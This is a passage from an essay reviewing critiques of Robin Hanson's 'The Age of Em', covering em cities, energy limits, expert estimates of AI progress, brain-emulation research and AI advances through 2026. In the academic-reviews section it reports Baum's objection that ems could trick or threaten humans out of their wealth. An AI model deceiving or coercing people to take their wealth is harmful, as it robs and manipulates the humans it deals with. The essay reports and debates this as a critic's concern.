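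Hanson complained that Caplan had used the wrong standard. He had asked for a comparison with the academic literature, but Caplan gave his personal judgement and cited no sources. Hanson hoped that other economists would join in. Even if Hanson's forecast met his standard perfectly, that would show only that he had applied accepted theory correctly, and not that the theory holds for ems.

### The academic reviews

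*The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Seth Baum, 2017), the first academic review, appeared in the journal Futures and used the cities as its example of a strained extrapolation. Baum welcomed Hanson's use of social science and called the book by far the most detailed description of an em world. However, he noticed that Hanson's source for the claim on page 215 that agglomeration benefits would continue for ems is a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum accepted that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but said this does not follow.

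A large data centre shows that one company can save money by running many machines together. But agglomeration benefits also come from contact between different firms and workers, and we can learn little about those benefits from a data centre's size.

In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson was surprised that Baum had any doubts. He had taught urban economics, and he thought economists understood in some detail many of the forces that concentrate or disperse activity. He repeated the congestion argument, added that most of the forces favouring concentration would remain strong, and called it "a quite safe prediction" that ems would cluster in cities. His wording in the book was less confident. He did not say which forces would remain strong or why, although that was what Baum had questioned.

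Baum also thought that Hanson had built his own preferences into the em world. Hanson has long promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and he gives several pages to them and to auctions for combinations of goods. Hanson answered that futurists routinely imagine better machines but no better institutions, and that he expects a more competitive world to adopt both. The argument is reasonable, but Farrell's doubts about efficiency apply to it. The argument also has more bearing on how em cities would allocate space than on how large they would be.

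Baum's other main objection was that ems clever enough to dominate the economy could trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Hanson replied that intelligence and wealth are only weakly correlated today, and that retirees keep great wealth despite having less power than younger people.

The sociologist Steve Fuller reviewed the book for the Journal of Posthuman Studies, and Hanson posted extracts with his replies before the review came out. Fuller feared that ems would come to neglect humans and find them as hard to understand as humans find other primates. He suggested giving humans a formal place in the ems' legal and political system. Hanson said he had imagined humans and ems sharing the same institutions, as retirees and workers do now. He said humans could live where they liked, but limited means would encourage them to move away from places where ems concentrate. He agreed that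 if ems changed enough, they could eventually see humans somewhat as humans see animals.

Fuller also argued that computers need too much energy to replace the human brain on a large scale. This objection applies to the whole scenario but is especially serious for dense cities. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If an em used the same power at human speed, and its needs rose in proportion to its speed, a kilo-em would use 20 kilowatts. A billion kilo-ems would then use 20 terawatts, roughly as much as the world uses today. In one city of 177 square kilometres, that would produce more than 100 kilowatts of heat per square metre, about a hundred times the strength of full sunlight.

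Hanson replied that he expects ems to use much less energy than a brain running at the same speed, and he doubted that energy would limit the em economy during the year or two it would last. With hardware a hundred times as efficient as the brain, the heat from a billion kilo-ems in that city would fall to about the strength of full sunlight. Even at that efficiency, a trillion kilo-ems, a number within the range Hanson considers possible, would need about ten times the energy the world uses now.

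## From 2016 to 2026: would brain emulation come before other AI?

Hanson's forecast depends on ems arriving well before other AI can do most jobs. Otherwise, there would be little work for ems, and no em economy to build the cities. He expects ems within about a century and assumes that other AI will then be less than halfway to human ability. Critics of this premise were judging the whole scenario, not just the cities.

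### How Hanson estimated the arrival of other AI

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. After going back to an AI conference in 2012, Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next few years he put the same question to experts he met. He asked each of them about one subfield, as people had defined it 20 years earlier. These are some of their answers:

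| Year | Expert | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
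| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

A field that covers 10 percent of the distance to human level every 20 years takes 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5 percent takes 400. The first 20 of those years had already passed. In the book, Hanson estimates that half of the subfields will take two to four centuries to reach human level. He expects broadly capable AI to take even longer, because it probably needs human-level ability in most subfields. At the same pace, a century covers another 25 to 50 percent of the distance, which roughly matches his "less than halfway".

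Hanson ties progress in AI to economic growth, so he doesn't expect the remaining progress to take centuries once ems exist. Three centuries at today's growth rate is 20 doublings. If ems arrived at the halfway point, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. By the same arithmetic, if ems arrived when other AI was nine-tenths of the way there, the em era would last about two months, leaving very little time to build giant cities.

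The estimate comes from Hanson's informal sample of about 15 experts. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares this sample with a much larger 2016 survey of AI researchers, which asked a similar question. Extrapolating from Hanson's sample gives 372 years to human-level AI, while the larger survey gives 36. The figure rises to 142 among the larger survey's respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield.

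The assumption of a constant pace was also becoming doubtful. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* tabulated the earlier answers, in which only one expert, in the slowest subfield, had noticed any acceleration. But all three experts Hanson added between July 2015 and July 2016 said progress had recently sped up.

Later critics also pointed out that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold in those 20 years. If every further 5 percent of progress needed another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress would need about 10^56 times as much computing, far more than evolution needed to produce the human brain. Experts' percentages more likely rise slowly at first and much faster near the end.

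### Alexander's objections in 2016

Alexander thought Hanson had used a double standard. Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, and relied on conversations with experts he happened to meet. He did not ask neuroscientists a comparable question about emulation. Instead, he cited a few articles by enthusiastic futurists to support his estimate of about a century.

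Hanson had a reason to distrust the surveys, since researchers probably know more about past progress in their own subfield than about the future of the whole field. A 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also found that the surveys, including Hanson's, had not chosen AI scientists by any objective criterion, except for a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. But neither point explains why Hanson accepted weaker evidence for emulation than for AI.

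Hanson also had to explain why a richer world with more AI researchers would not speed up AI progress. He argued that extra research funding usually yields much less than proportional progress, and cited a 2011 study. Alexander found that the study related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. It did not cover other fields or private research, which Alexander said often has larger effects. The objection looks stronger now, because private companies paid for much of the AI progress that followed.

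Alexander argued more broadly that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. They built cars without imitating muscle, aeroplanes that do not flap their wings, and power stations that do not work like cells. Hanson could answer that copying a brain takes less understanding than designing a mind, but engineers must still know which details of a brain they can leave out. Researchers had not managed to simulate a convincing nematode, a worm with only a few hundred neurons, and a $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had failed, while AI programs were already beating chess grandmasters.

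In his mostly favourable *Book review*, the investor Peter McCluskey was least sure of Hanson's assumption that intelligence is so hard to understand that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch.

### Can engineers copy a brain?

Jones, the physicist who doubted Hanson's use of social science, also doubted that mind uploading would be possible any time soon. Hanson quotes his argument in *Age of Em Criticism*. Engineers design computers so that the exact voltage in each switch does not matter, as long as it counts as a zero or a one. An emulator can therefore copy the zeros and ones and ignore the physics underneath. Jones saw no reason to expect evolution to have given the brain such a digital layer. Without one, he argued, an emulation would need a model of how the brain develops and changes that is accurate down to its molecules.

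Hanson replied that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, even though brains evolved. This appeal to expert opinion does not settle how much detail an em would need. Jones's argument is not conclusive either, because brains keep working despite a lot of random noise, and a copy might also tolerate some errors. If Jones is right, emulation would still be possible, but it would be much more expensive and arrive later.

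Sandberg, who has worked on the feasibility of emulation, thought there was a fairly strong case for its feasibility but that Hanson had hardly made it. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he warned that the book could look like an exercise in assuming something outrageous and working out the consequences. He expected much of the debate to be about whether emulation is feasible.

Hanson replied to Alexander that the likelihood of the scenario is a side topic, and that he claims less expertise on it than on what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change. This is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, which can be correct even if its condition never comes true. But Hanson also expected his analysis to be useful in at least 10 percent of possible futures, and that figure depends on whether ems come first.

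### Brain emulation since 2016

Researchers have since made progress with small animals. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the nematode *C. elegans* since 1986. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues connected a model of 136 of those neurons to a simulated body, which wriggles towards food much as a real worm does. The wiring diagram does not give the strength of each connection, so the team adjusted the strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms, which means it represents a typical worm rather than a particular one.

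Also in 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate most of the brain and correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and make the fly feed. They treated all neurons as identical simple units and left out learning and many of the chemical signals that change how neurons behave.

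In 2025, the MICrONS consortium reported mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. That is roughly 1/500 of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one. Later that year, American and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from general data on cell types and connections, so it lacks the memories and habits of an individual mouse, whereas an em would need those of a particular person.

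*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that human brain emulation still lacks sufficiently detailed scans of a whole brain, the neuroscience to interpret them, and perhaps enough computing power. It gives Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts experts' dates in the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming that no human-level AI arrives before then. These dates are consistent with Hanson's estimate of about a century or earlier than it, so emulation is not late by his schedule, although other AI has advanced much further than emulation.

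### Other AI since 2016

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, mostly for software tasks. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

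The same month, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. AI has also caught up in Hanson's own line of work. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He counts conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, among the remaining challenges, and Hanson tries to answer a very large one in his book.

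These results are hard to convert into Hanson's percentages, but "less than halfway" no longer describes AI's abilities in language, mathematics or programming. Physical work is further behind. Many others also expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the general public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records had all underestimated it.

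Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do everything people do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a summary of a debate between two of them, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

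Many people began to expect advanced AI sooner after METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz described in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). One group, the AI Futures Project, put a 35 to 65 percent chance on AI matching top experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the report is evidence only about automating AI research, and that a lack of data, for example, might hold back progress in other fields.

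That objection could add years to the forecasts, but Hanson's scenario requires a much longer delay. Even Erdil's date of 2040 is earlier than the mid-2040s, the earliest date in the LessWrong memo for emulating a human brain. According to the memo, most of the potential value of emulation lies in a narrow scenario where a worldwide moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature, and such a moratorium is unlikely. Advanced AI might speed up brain emulation, but ems would then enter an economy where other AI already did the work.

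### Hanson's current view

In September 2019, Hanson still thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He gave his clearest later answer in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine survey of AI experts conducted when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. His median date was about 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

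That is a much weaker claim than the book's premise. If brain emulation and other AI are almost equally likely to come first, there is a good chance they will arrive close together, and the em era would then be short even if emulation came first.

Hanson was cautious because impressive AI demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. One persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research, and he concluded that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go. He preferred to compare how much the economy pays for AI with how much it pays for human workers. AI's share had long been tiny and had risen very slowly. This measure is less likely to mislead than a demonstration, but it gives late warning, because companies take time to adopt a new technology and competition can lower its price.

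In 2026 Hanson was using language models as research assistants. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #170* quotes him as saying that their first efforts are decent but that they "can't be trusted on their own". He has not dropped the em scenario, and gave a talk called "The Age of Em" at *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026* (2026), an event held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

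### Which parts of the city forecast need ems?

If other AI comes first, some of the forecast, such as rapid growth, could still apply to the cities or data centres where that AI runs. Sandberg pointed out in his review that the economic argument depends on being able to copy workers, whether they are ems or other AI. Hanson agrees, and wrote in the magazine survey that an economy with human-level AI of either kind could double every few months.

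The forecasts about cooling and density also carry over easily to other kinds of AI. A processor gives off the same heat whether it runs an em or a language model. If the hardware is valuable enough, its owners can afford the pipes, the tall buildings and the expensive land near the centre. Cooling makes a dense city possible, but the owners would still need a reason to put so much hardware in one place.

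Hanson's main reason for expecting ems to gather in cities is the 15-kilometre limit, which comes from human reaction time. Other AI has no fixed reaction time. Its designers can have it send long messages instead of holding a conversation, or do other work while it waits for a reply. The limit would apply only to fast systems that have to respond to one another constantly, and its size would depend on their design.

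In 2026, operators of AI data centres pack processors tightly within each site, because processors training a model together must exchange data very quickly. They also group many sites in places with good network connections, above all in northern Virginia. But companies have put several of the largest new AI sites where they could get power and land, including Abilene in Texas, Memphis in Tennessee and rural Louisiana. In 2025 Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, so that they could work on the same training job. This pattern looks more like the scattered data centres that Hanson's early readers predicted than like one giant city, although today's AI economy is tiny compared with the one he describes.

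The social life of em cities depends most on ems being copies of people. Hanson expects them to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places, usually running faster than they do at work. The districts for different speeds would also divide ems by status, with faster ems ranking higher. In city politics, votes might count in proportion to speed, and the main players would be "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Shifting coalitions of clans could make lobbying very costly. This all assumes that ems get tired, enjoy company, care about status and trust their own copies. Other AI might have some of these traits if it learned them from people or its designers wanted them, but running on similar hardware would not produce them.
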